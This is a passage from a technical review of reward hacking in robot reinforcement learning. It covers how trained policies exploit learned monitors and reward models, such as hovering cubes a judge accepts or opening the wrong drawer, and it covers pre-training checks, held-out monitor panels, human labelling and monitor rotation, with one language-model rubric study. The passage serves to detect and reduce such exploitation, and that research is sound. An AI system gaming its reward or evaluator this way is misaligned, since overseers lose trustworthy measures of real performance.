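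A team can separate the two causes by training two copies of the policy from the same start, with the same method and number of attempts. One copy learns from the monitor's verdicts and the other from the ground-truth outcome, and the same fixed monitor then scores both. Changes that appear in both copies can occur without exploitation of the monitor. If the monitor accepts more failures from the copy trained on its verdicts, that is evidence that those verdicts affected what the policy learned. If one copy has improved much more than the other, the team should also compare them at similar success rates, since improvement alone can change the mix of failures.

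An earlier run of the tray experiment included this comparison. Each version made 10,000 attempts after the first adjustment:

| Training | Hovers | Accepted hovers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,592 | 490 | 31% |
| Filtered by the judge | 469 | 225 | 48% |
| Filtered by the true outcome | 176 | 87 | 49% |

The share of hovers that the judge accepted rose by 17 points, but it rose just as much when training used only true outcomes (last row), so the rise does not show that the policy learned to fool the judge. Averaged over seeds, the difference between the two trained versions was −2.5 points, with an interval from −8.8 to 3.8.

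Filtering by the judge left more failures than filtering by the true outcome did, with about 2.7 times as many hovers and 2.6 times as many accepted hovers. A team that compared only the share of hovers accepted would miss this difference.

In the drawer experiments, the same comparison does show that the reward changed the mix of failures. Wrong-object failures made up 17% of all failures for the starting policy, about 23% after training on true completion, and 33% after training on Robometer. The share rose to about 23% even without a monitor in training, so only the further rise to 33% is evidence of Robometer's influence.

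### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Using a model with parameters θ produces data with distribution *D*(θ). The model is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on *D*(θ), so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged.

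For a training monitor, θ would be the monitor's parameters, and *D*(θ) would be the rollouts of a policy trained on its verdicts. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms converges to stability no matter how the data respond to the model. But a stable monitor can still miss many failures if every alternative would do at least as badly on the same rollouts.

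Guan and colleagues relate their result to this theory, but the theory fits only loosely. The judge's verdicts had no effect on the truth-filtered policy, so the data would have changed in the same way without the judge. Perdomo and colleagues discuss such cases as concept drift, a broader term that covers changes in the data from any source. Their theory assumes that using the same model at different times produces the same data, but a fixed monitor faces a different policy after each round of training.

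### What an audit should report

Guan and colleagues recommend reporting four numbers for each important kind of failure:

- the policy's success rate
- how often that failure occurs, as a share of all attempts
- how often it occurs and the monitor accepts it, again as a share of all attempts
- the share of those failures that the monitor accepts

They also recommend reporting the underlying counts and the physical situations the audit sampled. Using an old miss rate can produce a wrong estimate of undetected failures even when the new failure rate is known. A team that applied the untrained policy's 31% miss rate to the truth-filtered policy's hovers would expect undetected hovers in about 0.5% of attempts, but the actual figure was 0.9%.

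The new miss rate becomes harder to measure as the policy improves, because failures become rarer. At the truth-filtered policy's hover rate, a team would need about 570 attempts to see ten hovers. If the monitor accepted five of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would still run from 19% to 81%.

Deliberately creating failures takes less effort than waiting for the policy to produce them, and it can still expose a monitor's weaknesses. The rim probe produced 160 hovers below the rim this way. Guan and colleagues recommend keeping such probes close to the physical boundary between success and failure, for example by holding a cube just above the tray floor. These probes measure how the monitor responds to chosen failures, but the team still has to run the current policy to find out how often those failures occur.

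## Can exploitation be predicted before training starts?

Researchers can predict whether training will make a failure more or less common, at least for a kind of failure that the starting policy already produces. Luo and colleagues did this for wrong-object failures by averaging a reward model's scores on at most a few hundred rollouts from the starting policy. The usual measures of a reward model's accuracy can miss such an increase because they also average over many failures that are easy to reject.

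### Why overall accuracy looks good

A reward model's AUROC is the share of success–failure pairs in which it scores the success higher, with ties counting as half. On 512 rollouts from the untrained drawer policy, Robometer's AUROC was 85.0%.

Those rollouts included 88 successes and 424 failures. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 72 of the failures, and most of the other 352 made little progress. Because each pair contains one kind of failure or the other, the overall figure is exactly a weighted average:

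overall AUROC = (72/424) × AUROC against wrong-object failures + (352/424) × AUROC against other failures

= 0.17 × 53.9% + 0.83 × 91.4% = 85.0%.

Robometer was therefore barely better than chance at distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures. Its overall AUROC would have been 76% even if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success. On the second drawer layout, across rollouts from before, during and after training, wrong-object failures usually scored higher than successes. The AUROC between the two was 37.2%, but the overall AUROC was still 81.3%.

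Reporting a separate AUROC for each kind of failure would expose this weakness, but it wouldn't show what training will do. Suppose every success scores 0.9, every wrong-object failure 0.6 and every other failure 0.1. The AUROC is then 100% against both kinds of failure. But with the drawer policy's starting mix of outcomes, the average score is only 0.31, so weak optimisation would still make wrong-object failures more common, because they score 0.6.

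### Similar error, different choices

A reward model's average error can be misleading for a similar reason. Luo and colleagues cite a general result by Fluri and colleagues (2025) that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is the gap between the best available outcome and the outcome that optimising the score produces. For example, a reward model might score 99% of rollouts correctly but give a perfect score to the other 1%, which all fail in the same way. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error would be at most 0.01, but a policy could get a perfect score by failing that way every time.

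*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured regret when models choose between recorded robot rollouts. Each model picked the rollout it scored highest out of 20. People had also rated the rollouts for progress from 1 to 5. The study then reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and counted a contradiction if a model gave the same rollout a 1 or 2 with one wording and a 4 or 5 with another.

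| Model choosing the rollout | Average error | Rollouts with contradictory scores | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | – | 1.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.97 | 61% | 1.33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.02 | 30% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 16% | 0.58 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.45 | 11% | 0.60 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average error, but Flash-Lite's choices were barely better than random. RoboReward had less than half of Sonnet's error but chose no better. This mismatch arose partly because Jeung and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the different wordings before computing its error, so contradictory scores could cancel out. Across 11 models, the rate of contradictions correlated with regret at 0.88.

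Rewording the instruction is therefore a useful test, and it needs no outcome labels. About seven wordings were enough to find most of the contradictions. But a model that is consistently wrong, such as one that ignores which drawer the instruction names, could pass any rewording test. RoboReward was among the most consistent models in this benchmark, yet training on it made wrong-object failures more common in the drawer task.

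### The check before training

Luo and colleagues propose a check with four steps:

1. Run the untrained policy on a set of test attempts.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward that training would use.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they compete with.

The last step applies the weak-optimisation rule from earlier. On the first drawer layout, wrong-object failures averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all rollouts, so the check flags Robometer.

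The check took 120 to 512 rollouts in these experiments, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can supply the labels. On a real robot, a person could label the rollouts by watching videos, which is feasible for a few hundred but not for every rollout in every training run.

Luo and colleagues also scored videos of the untrained policy's 120 trials on the real arm. Scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 across all trials, so the check would flag Robometer there too. This prediction is untested because all the training took place in simulation, and the wrong-object average comes from only ten trials.

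Published examples are a poor substitute for scoring the policy's own rollouts. *Robometer* shows robots that move smoothly but violate the instruction, while the model's progress estimate stays low throughout. These examples seem to conflict with the drawer results, but they show failures being detected with the progress estimate, whereas Luo and colleagues mostly used the model's success probability as the reward. The violations may also have been easier to recognise than a neighbouring drawer.

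### Which rollouts compete

In the drawer task, opening the upper drawer can replace almost any other outcome, so the right comparison is with all rollouts. The stacking task is different because the untrained policy chose a cube mainly by its position. With the near-red decoy, 74% of its stacks in one scene used the cube from the upper position, and 78% did after the cubes swapped places. In the other scene, the figures were 17% and 23%.

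The drawer comparison would have given a wrong prediction here. When the named cube was in the position Robometer favoured, stacks of the decoy averaged 0.52, above the 0.34 average for all rollouts, which would suggest that wrong-object failures would increase. The correct comparison is with stacks of the named cube, which averaged 0.73. It predicts no increase in wrong-object failures, and training eliminated them.

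When the robot trained with both a near-red and a blue decoy, the check also had to combine the two. Checked alone, the near-red decoy would have raised a flag, with 0.67 against 0.55 for the named cube. But the policy mostly chose positions the same way with either decoy, so it couldn't easily learn a separate preference for each. Pooled over both colours, the decoys averaged about 0.45 and the named cube 0.67. The check therefore predicted that the named cube's share of stacks would rise with each decoy, and it rose by 52 points with the near-red one and 47 with the blue one.

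A team can swap the objects and see whether the policy's choice follows the object or the position. The test still involves some judgement, and a team that chose the comparison after training could make the check agree with almost any result. Luo and colleagues fixed their stacking predictions and statistical tests before training.

### Nine correct predictions

The table compares the average score of wrong-object failures with the score of the rollouts they compete with. The last column shows how much more wrong-object failures rose, in percentage points, under the learned reward than under a reward for the true outcome.

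| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Score to beat | Flagged | Extra wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | +9.2 |
| Second drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | +5.3 |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 0.0 |
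| Stacking, decoy in favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | +68.8 |
| Stacking, named cube in favoured position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 0.0 |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 0.0 |

The check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine studies. Luo and colleagues made these predictions before training in every study except the two that trained on Robometer's unmodified score in the drawer task.

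This is a good record, but the nine studies aren't independent. They come from one research group and cover two tasks and three starting policies, and eight use some version of Robometer. The score gap also predicts the size of the effect poorly. It was 0.07 for the published recipe and 0.29 for the plain Robometer score, but both increased wrong-object failures by 9.2 points. The gaps differ partly because the recipe compresses its rewards into a much narrower range.

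Luo and colleagues tested the full reweighting formula more widely in the restricted set-up, where training only chooses among 24 noise inputs. Across 26 combinations of training run and decoy colour, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. They set the optimisation strength from each run's actual gain in reward, so the result is stronger evidence for the explanation than for a team's ability to forecast the size of the change before training.

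### Failures the check can miss

The team has to name a failure type before labeling examples of it. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that vision-language models notice dropped objects far more often than objects put in the wrong place. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a robot told to put a toy monkey on a towel ended the attempt still holding it above the towel, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored the attempt 5 out of 5. Wrong destinations and objects that the gripper hasn't released are therefore sensible types to label.

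A team can also watch the highest-scoring rollouts to find failures it hadn't thought of. In the stored rollouts from the second drawer layout, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures.

The failure also has to occur in the test rollouts. If it happens in 1% of attempts, the chance of seeing no examples is 30% with 120 rollouts and under 1% with 512. The few examples found would still give only a rough estimate of the average score, and a policy may develop a new failure during training.

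Evidence from language models suggests that whether a model discovers an exploit during training can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models learned to exploit a yes-or-no judge and collapsed in 5 of 10 training runs. Empty outputs made up 88% of the false acceptances. If all ten runs began with the same model, a check on that model's outputs could not have predicted which runs would collapse.

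Finally, the check compares averages, so it can pass a reward that gives a few failures extremely high scores. As the earlier arithmetic showed, strong optimisation can make those rare failures dominate even when the average score for their type is low.

### Putting the other objects back

When the check flags a reward, training more gently isn't enough, because the earlier checkpoints showed the same problem on a smaller scale. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that Robometer scores.

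After each simulated rollout, the system restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and renders the frame again. The robot and the named object stay where they were. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened the upper one, the new images show the arm in the same place, with the upper drawer back in its starting position. Robometer then scores these images with the original instruction.

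The repair lowered the average score of wrong-object failures in the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. It needs no outcome labels and doesn't change Robometer.

The policies trained on the re-rendered images did about as well as those trained on true completion. In the simulated drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points, compared with 14.5 under true completion, and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points in both cases. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had favoured the decoy, success rose from 19% to 82%, and no test attempt ended with the decoy stacked.

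On the real arm, the re-rendered policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. This 13-point reduction has a margin of error of 10 points. Success was about the same, at 18.3% and 17.5%. The re-rendered policies ran after the others instead of alternating with them, so hardware changes over time could have affected the comparison.

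A control experiment confirmed that moving the objects back reduced how often the policies stacked the decoy. When Luo and colleagues re-rendered the images without moving anything, the three stacking policies still stacked it in 47 to 91 of 128 attempts.

The repaired reward ignores what happens to unnamed objects, so a policy can open both drawers without losing reward. The share of attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 4.7 points, similar to the 5.0-point rise under true completion, which also ignores that drawer. The repair wouldn't correct a mistake about the named object, such as scoring a missed grasp as a success. It could also be misleading in tasks where the robot has to move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a cup blocking the drawer.

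Training directly on a real robot would be harder because there is no simulator state to restore. An image-editing model might be able to put the objects back, but its errors would become part of the reward.

### Two simpler repairs that failed

One simpler idea is to score each rollout twice, first with an instruction naming the middle drawer and then with one naming the top drawer, and subtract the second score from the first. If Robometer distinguished the drawers, the difference would be high for successes and low for wrong-object failures.

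However, subtraction can't recover a distinction that the original scores don't contain. In the rescored rollouts described earlier, naming the top drawer raised the average score of successes from 0.68 to 0.75 and barely changed that of wrong-object failures, from 0.62 to 0.60. Subtracting the top-drawer score left successes with an average of about −0.07 and wrong-object failures with about +0.02. The AUROC between them was 19%, so the new score usually ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

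Another possible rule gives no reward if any unnamed object moves by more than 1 mm. This failed because the robot often nudged other drawers while opening the right one. Of the untrained policy's 88 successes, 85 moved another drawer by more than 1 mm and would have earned nothing. Training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts. Wrong-object failures also fell, from 72 to 29, but mainly because the robot now rarely opened any drawer far enough to count. A looser limit would reject fewer successes but also allow more unwanted movement.

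### Searching for false acceptances

The check covers failures that the policy happens to produce. A search instead creates test cases to find failures that the monitor accepts. This is similar to fuzzing, in which software engineers run a program on many varied inputs to find bugs.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing to programs that check language models' mathematical answers, tool calls and code. It runs each test output through both a buggy checker and a stricter one, then records where their verdicts differ. The bugs include accepting the first number in a response as the final answer and treating printed text as proof that a program works.

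For a robot monitor, the simulator's record of the true outcome could replace the stricter checker. The search would vary things like object positions, camera angles and where the arm stops, then make further changes to the failed rollouts with the highest scores. It should include only rollouts that a robot could physically produce, because an arbitrarily altered image might score high without revealing anything a policy could exploit.

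Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the false acceptances that such a search finds, but write that no one in robotics has yet run one against a learned verifier. A brief review of work published after their survey found no counterexample.

Some existing experiments come close. Guan and colleagues held cubes just above a tray floor to test a judge, but they chose the heights by hand. Jeung and colleagues systematically varied the wording of instructions, but used existing rollouts. Provael, an open-source tool that Wan and colleagues describe, attacks robot policies in simulation to provoke unsafe behaviour, but it searches for weaknesses in the policy, not in a learned monitor.

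Gupta and Joshi point out that a false acceptance found this way matters for training only if the policy can reach the behaviour that triggers it. A search that finds no false acceptances is reassuring only about the kinds of cases it tried. The tray judge's original test images, for example, included no hovers below the rim.

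## How do held-out monitors reveal exploitation, and when do they stop working?

A held-out monitor can reveal exploitation because training doesn't reward the policy for satisfying it. If the training monitor's scores rise and the held-out monitor's don't, the policy has probably raised its score by exploiting errors that only the training monitor makes. The comparison stops working when both monitors make the same errors, or when a team uses the held-out scores to make training decisions.

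### Scoring the same rollouts twice

Wan and colleagues propose a procedure that uses a panel, meaning a group of monitors the policy never trained on. At each checkpoint, the team scores the same rollouts with the training monitor and with the panel, and reports the share of accepted rollouts that the panel rejects. Over the whole run, it also reports

gain ratio = rise in the panel's score / rise in the training monitor's score.

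The numbers below are invented, for a team that runs 200 rollouts at each checkpoint.

| | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Training monitor accepts | 40% | 70% |
| Panel accepts | 38% | 50% |
| Both accept | 36% | 48% |

The training monitor's pass rate rises by 30 points and the panel's by 12, so the gain ratio is 0.4. Of the rollouts the training monitor accepts, the panel rejects 4 of every 40 at the start (10%) and 22 of every 70 at the end (31%).

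A ratio near one means that the panel's score for the policy rose about as much as the training monitor's, and a ratio near zero means that the panel's score barely changed. A negative ratio means that the panel's score fell while the training monitor's rose.

However, the ratio can fall below one without exploitation. If a monitor's error rates stay fixed, its pass rate rises by *J* points for every point of true improvement, where *J* is again 1 minus the two error rates. Suppose *J* is 0.8 for the training monitor and 0.6 for a stricter panel that rejects many real successes. If true success rises by 20 points, the pass rates rise by 16 and 12 points, and the ratio is 0.75. To know what ratio to expect from real improvement, a team therefore needs either an estimate of *J* for both or a second copy of the policy trained on true outcomes. The second copy also helps interpret the rejection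 share, which can rise through coverage shift alone.

The ratio is unstable when the training monitor's gain is small, because the calculation divides by that gain. In the invented example, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.1 to 0.6. If the training monitor's pass rate had risen by only 3 points, the margin of error on that rise would be nearly 10 points, and the ratio could take almost any value, positive or negative. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both gains next to the ratio.

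### Monitors that share errors

Suppose a panel of three monitors decides by majority vote, and each monitor wrongly accepts 20% of failures. If their errors are independent, the panel accepts about 10% of failures. If all three accept the same failures, the panel accepts 20%, and adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't help.

Robometer and RoboReward have this problem on the drawer task. Luo and colleagues scored all their trained policies with Robometer, which makes it possible to calculate what would have happened if Robometer had been the held-out monitor:

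| Policies trained on | Success | Wrong-object failure | Rise in training reward | Rise in Robometer score | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points | 0.095 | 0.057 | 0.60 |
| True completion | +14.5 points | +1.9 points | 0.163 | 0.067 | 0.41 |

Robometer's score rose by almost the same amount for both groups, although one had mostly learned to open the wrong drawer. The group trained on RoboReward even had the higher gain ratio (0.60 against 0.41), though the difference means little in itself because the ratios compare quantities on different scales (a rescaled rating, a drawer's opening and a success probability). A team that relied on Robometer to check RoboReward would have seen no reason for concern.

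This isn't surprising, since the two models share training data and a base model family. Monitors are more likely to make different errors if they measure different things and have different camera positions, training data and base models. Having different developers is weak evidence that two monitors differ in any of these ways.

Luo and colleagues' success classifier differs from Robometer in three ways. It is a simple logistic model, it was trained on labelled rollouts of the drawer task, and it uses features from the policy's own two cameras instead of the reward model's separate camera. Luo and colleagues used both monitors to rank the same 20,992 rollouts from the second drawer layout. Of the 256 that Robometer scored highest, 156 were wrong-object failures, compared with 2 of the classifier's top 256. The comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most, but training on labels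 from this task probably helped a lot.

Changing only the camera can also be enough to reveal exploitation. In the rim probe, Guan and colleagues' judge rejected every low hover when given the overhead view. A panel of three different models that all used the front camera might have missed most of these hovers.

Using several model families helps less if they all share the same difficulty. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* that current vision-language models still struggle to judge small visual differences between success and failure. They fine-tuned a model on pairs of successful and failed rollouts from the policy itself, and it recognised subtle failures better than earlier progress models. A panel of only off-the-shelf vision-language models could agree that a cube is resting on the tray floor when the gripper is still holding it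 a centimetre above the floor.

### Checking the panel against human labels

A small set of human labels can show whether the panel is reliable. Some of these labels need to come from rollouts that both the training monitor and the panel accept, because their shared errors are found there and labeling only the disagreements would miss them.

In the invented example, both monitors accept 96 of the 200 rollouts at the last checkpoint. If a person labels a random sample of 50 of these and finds 4 failures, the estimated failure rate is 8%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 19%. Even if all 50 were successes, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%. With 16 failures among 200 labels, the interval would narrow to 5% to 13%.

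The person should also label the 44 rollouts that the training monitor accepted and the panel rejected. If 35 of them failed, most of these rejections are correct. If only 10 failed, the panel is mostly rejecting successes, and its errors largely explain the low gain ratio.

Both checks should cover the first and last checkpoints, because the panel's error rate can change as the policy's failures change. Wan and colleagues recommend the same comparison for the training monitor.

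Human labels don't make up for too few trials. In an early hardware test on the second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues ran each policy 40 times. Wrong-object failures occurred in 22.5% of runs before Robometer training and 37.5% after. The interval for this 15-point difference ran from −5 to +33.5 points, so the test couldn't show whether the failure rate had increased.

### How a held-out monitor gets used up

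A held-out monitor becomes a selection criterion when a team uses its scores to choose a policy or adjust training. Suppose a team trains ten policies with different settings and keeps the one with the highest score from the held-out panel. The panel wasn't used to train any of them, but the choice favors policies whose failures the panel tends to accept. The same thing happens when the team stops training because the panel score is falling, or rewords the training monitor's prompt until the resulting policy scores well with the panel.

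Selection puts much less pressure on the monitor than training does. Choosing among ten policies uses ten average scores, while a single training run on the drawer task used thousands of individual scores. But a project can involve dozens of these choices, and usually nobody counts them.

When a team reuses a test to pick a winner, luck in the sample or bias in the monitor can mislead it. Testing the winner on new rollouts removes the effect of luck but not the monitor's bias.

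The best-known remedy for repeated use of a test addresses only scores that are high by luck. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied analysts who repeatedly use the same held-out data. In one demonstration, the labels were random, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The analyst chose variables that seemed to predict the label in both the training and held-out data. The resulting classifier scored above 60% on the held-out data, purely because the analyst had used that data to choose the variables.

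Their solution, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. For each question, the program compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training average, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. Each noisy answer uses up part of a fixed budget, and the program stops answering when the budget runs out. The analyst can therefore ask a very large number of questions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

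The guarantee assumes that the data points are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that each question asks for the average of a bounded quantity, and that the analyst has no other access to the held-out data. How well this fits depends on what a robotics team is reusing:

- A fixed set of labelled rollouts for choosing prompts, thresholds or panel members fits quite well, if the team drew the rollouts at random and nobody watches them while making those choices.
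- A fixed set of simulated starting positions also fits, but a simulator can usually generate new ones at little cost, which is simpler.
- Physical trials fit poorly. Lighting, wear and the way people reset the scene change over time. And because every new policy needs new trials anyway, there is little stored data to protect.

Small samples are another obstacle. The 2015 demonstration had 10,000 held-out examples. With 100 labelled rollouts, chance can move a success rate by nearly 10 points, so a program that reports only larger differences couldn't help a team choose between policies 5 points apart.

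More fundamentally, Thresholdout would keep the estimate of the panel's average score accurate, but it would not make the panel's verdicts correct. If the panel wrongly accepts the upper drawer, the team would get a reliable estimate of a score that counts this error as a success.

The simplest protection is to use one panel for decisions during development and keep another monitor, or a set of human labels, for a single final test. Fixing decisions in advance also helps. Luo and colleagues always reported the policy from the 40th training round, and they didn't use evaluations from earlier rounds to choose checkpoints or settings. For the larger hardware study, they fixed the main comparison before the first trial.

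### The nearest direct test, on language models

According to a survey by Wan and colleagues, nobody in robotics had measured how a learned monitor's agreement with people diverges from the benefit of training on it. A search of later work found no robot study that ran the full panel procedure.

The closest test comes from language models. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, such as a fact the answer should mention. A language-model grader decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

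They compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three different companies. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the training grader and the panel score answers to the same 300 test questions. They then took the criteria that the training grader accepted now but hadn't accepted at the previous checkpoint, and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected:

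| Training grader | Subject | Newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Training larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters) against the weak grader on the medical questions raised rejections by a similar amount, about 25 points.

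Part of this rise might not be exploitation. The measure covers only newly accepted criteria, so if real improvement slows while the grader keeps making random errors, those errors make up a growing share. But a separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, suggests that the answers did get worse. With the weak grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the gain lasted with the stronger grader.

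The panel's agreement with human experts was less reassuring. On about 3,200 expert labels per subject, the three panel members had macro-F1 scores between 79 and 81, where 100 is perfect agreement and accepted and rejected criteria count equally. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training grader, scored 80, so the panel was no better on this test. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The labelled answers came from older GPT-4 models, not from the policies trained against a grader, so the panel's accuracy on those policies' answers, which matter most here, is unknown. Each setting had only one training run.

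The panel also missed flaws that the rubrics gave little weight. Judges using the rubric chose the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger grader over the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three judge models chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also much longer and less accurate. HealthBench couldn't settle the disagreement, because it also grades by rubric and mostly rewards inclusion.

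Using monitors from different model families doesn't protect a panel from a flaw in the definition of success they are all given. A panel that scored only how far the middle drawer opened would accept rollouts that also opened another drawer, whichever models were on it.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar procedure with one held-out judge, which grades the same answers as the training judge every 20 steps. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove a growing gap between their scores. This is true if the bias adds the same amount to every answer's score. But a judge that overrates one kind of failure inflates the average score more as that failure becomes more common. If both judges overrate it equally, the failure doesn't widen the gap.

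Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to decide when to stop training while keeping the panel held out. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collect its answers, and measure how much less likely the model is to give those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In every run, it reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The training reward was still near its highest at the end, even when the panel's score had begun to fall. The method hasn't been shown to work for robots.

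### FIND and its human evaluation

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that comes closer to an independent check. In FIND, a Franka arm practises eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so that one attempt can start where another ended. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, chooses which task to practise, favouring those with low recent success. After the attempt, it compares images from before and after and decides whether the robot succeeded. That verdict is the reward and also influences which tasks the robot practises next. The underlying policy, π0.5, stays frozen while a smaller network learns to correct its actions.

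The success rate that FIND tracks during practice is an average of recent verdicts from GPT-5.6 Terra, the same model that supplies the reward. It reached 70.4% at the end of training. That figure alone doesn't show whether the policy got better at the task or only learned to get favorable verdicts.

Fang and colleagues therefore also had people judge separate test rollouts. The robot attempted every task 20 times at regular intervals in each of five training runs, and the researchers didn't use these attempts as training data or to choose tasks. The success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. The final figure comes from 800 rollouts, so chance in individual attempts adds an uncertainty of only about 3 points either way, though differences between runs add more. This is good evidence that the policy really improved, and it doesn't depend on the model's verdicts being right.

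It is weaker evidence that the policy didn't exploit the model at all. The 70.4% and the 71.9% come from different rollouts, and each practice attempt starts from the scene the previous one left, which may be harder than a test's starting scene. False acceptances during practice could raise the 70.4% while harder starting scenes lower it, so the two figures could match even if the policy exploited the model. Scoring the 800 final test rollouts with GPT-5.6 Terra would give its false acceptance rate directly. At the reported 2.6 seconds per verdict, this would take about 35 minutes.

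The model's accuracy before training is also less certain than it appears. GPT-5.6 Terra judged all 100 labelled image pairs correctly, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.6%. Fang and colleagues chose it from five models partly because of its score on those same pairs, so the score isn't an independent test of its accuracy. The pairs also couldn't include any new kinds of failure that the policy developed during training.

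The other four models, which include Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Kimi K3, got between 95% and 98% of the pairs right. They could have formed a panel at little extra cost, since the before-and-after images already existed. But their accuracies don't show whether they made mistakes on the same pairs, and all of them would have judged the same two images from the same camera.

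## Do rotating, combining or retraining monitors reduce exploitation?

A team with several monitors can train on all of them instead of holding some out for testing. This helps to the extent that the monitors accept different failures. If they all accept the same failure, such as the upper drawer, the team has to change a monitor, usually by retraining it on labelled failures.

### Rotation

Monitor rotation changes which monitor supplies the training signal each round. Suppose monitors A, B and C accept 60%, 10% and 10% of wrong-object failures. If the rounds are short, the policy changes little in each one, so it effectively trains on the monitors' average score. The average acceptance rate is about 27%. If all three monitors accept 60%, the average is also 60%, so rotation doesn't lower it.

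Whether 27% is low enough depends on how the other rollouts score. If every monitor accepts all successes and 10% of failures other than wrong-object ones, the average score for the first drawer policy's starting mix of outcomes is 33% with A alone and 28% with rotation. Training on A alone would quickly make wrong-object failures more common, because they score 60%. With rotation they score 27%, just below the average, so they would become slightly rarer.

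As optimisation gets stronger, the overlap between the monitors' errors matters more than their average error rate. A failure that only A accepts gets a third of the reward for a success and eventually disappears, while one that all three accept gets the full reward and persists. If all three accept the same tenth of wrong-object failures, those failures end up at about 8% of rollouts, counting only successes and wrong-object failures. With A alone, the figure is 33%.

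In the reweighting formula, the length of the rounds makes no difference. Each round multiplies a rollout's probability by exp(score/β), so a full cycle multiplies it by

exp((score from A + score from B + score from C)/β),

whatever the order. Real training has a limited number of rollouts, and a long round with a bad monitor, such as Robometer in the restricted drawer runs, can leave the next monitor few successes to reinforce. A team that stops partway through a cycle also ends up with a policy that has had more training on some monitors than on others.

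Luo and colleagues published enough scores to apply their check to two rotations before anyone trains on them. On the first drawer layout, wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 from Robometer and 0.95 from RoboReward, or 0.78 together. The averages across all rollouts were 0.32 and 0.79, or 0.56 together. Wrong-object failures still score well above the combined average, so rotating these two reward models should make these failures more common.

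The other rotation shows that a good monitor can fail to correct a bad one if its scores vary less. On the second layout, the success classifier trained on simulator labels gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.05, below its overall average of 0.12. Robometer gave them 0.70, above its overall average of 0.34. Alternating equally between the two gives 0.38 for wrong-object failures and 0.23 overall, so the check would still flag the reward. The classifier would need about five times Robometer's weight to cancel the error, because it scores these failures only 0.07 below its overall average, while Robometer scores them 0.36 above its own.

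Rotation takes little compute, because each rollout needs only one score. However, every monitor in the rotation becomes a training monitor, so the team needs a separate monitor for testing.

### Multiplying scores or taking the lowest

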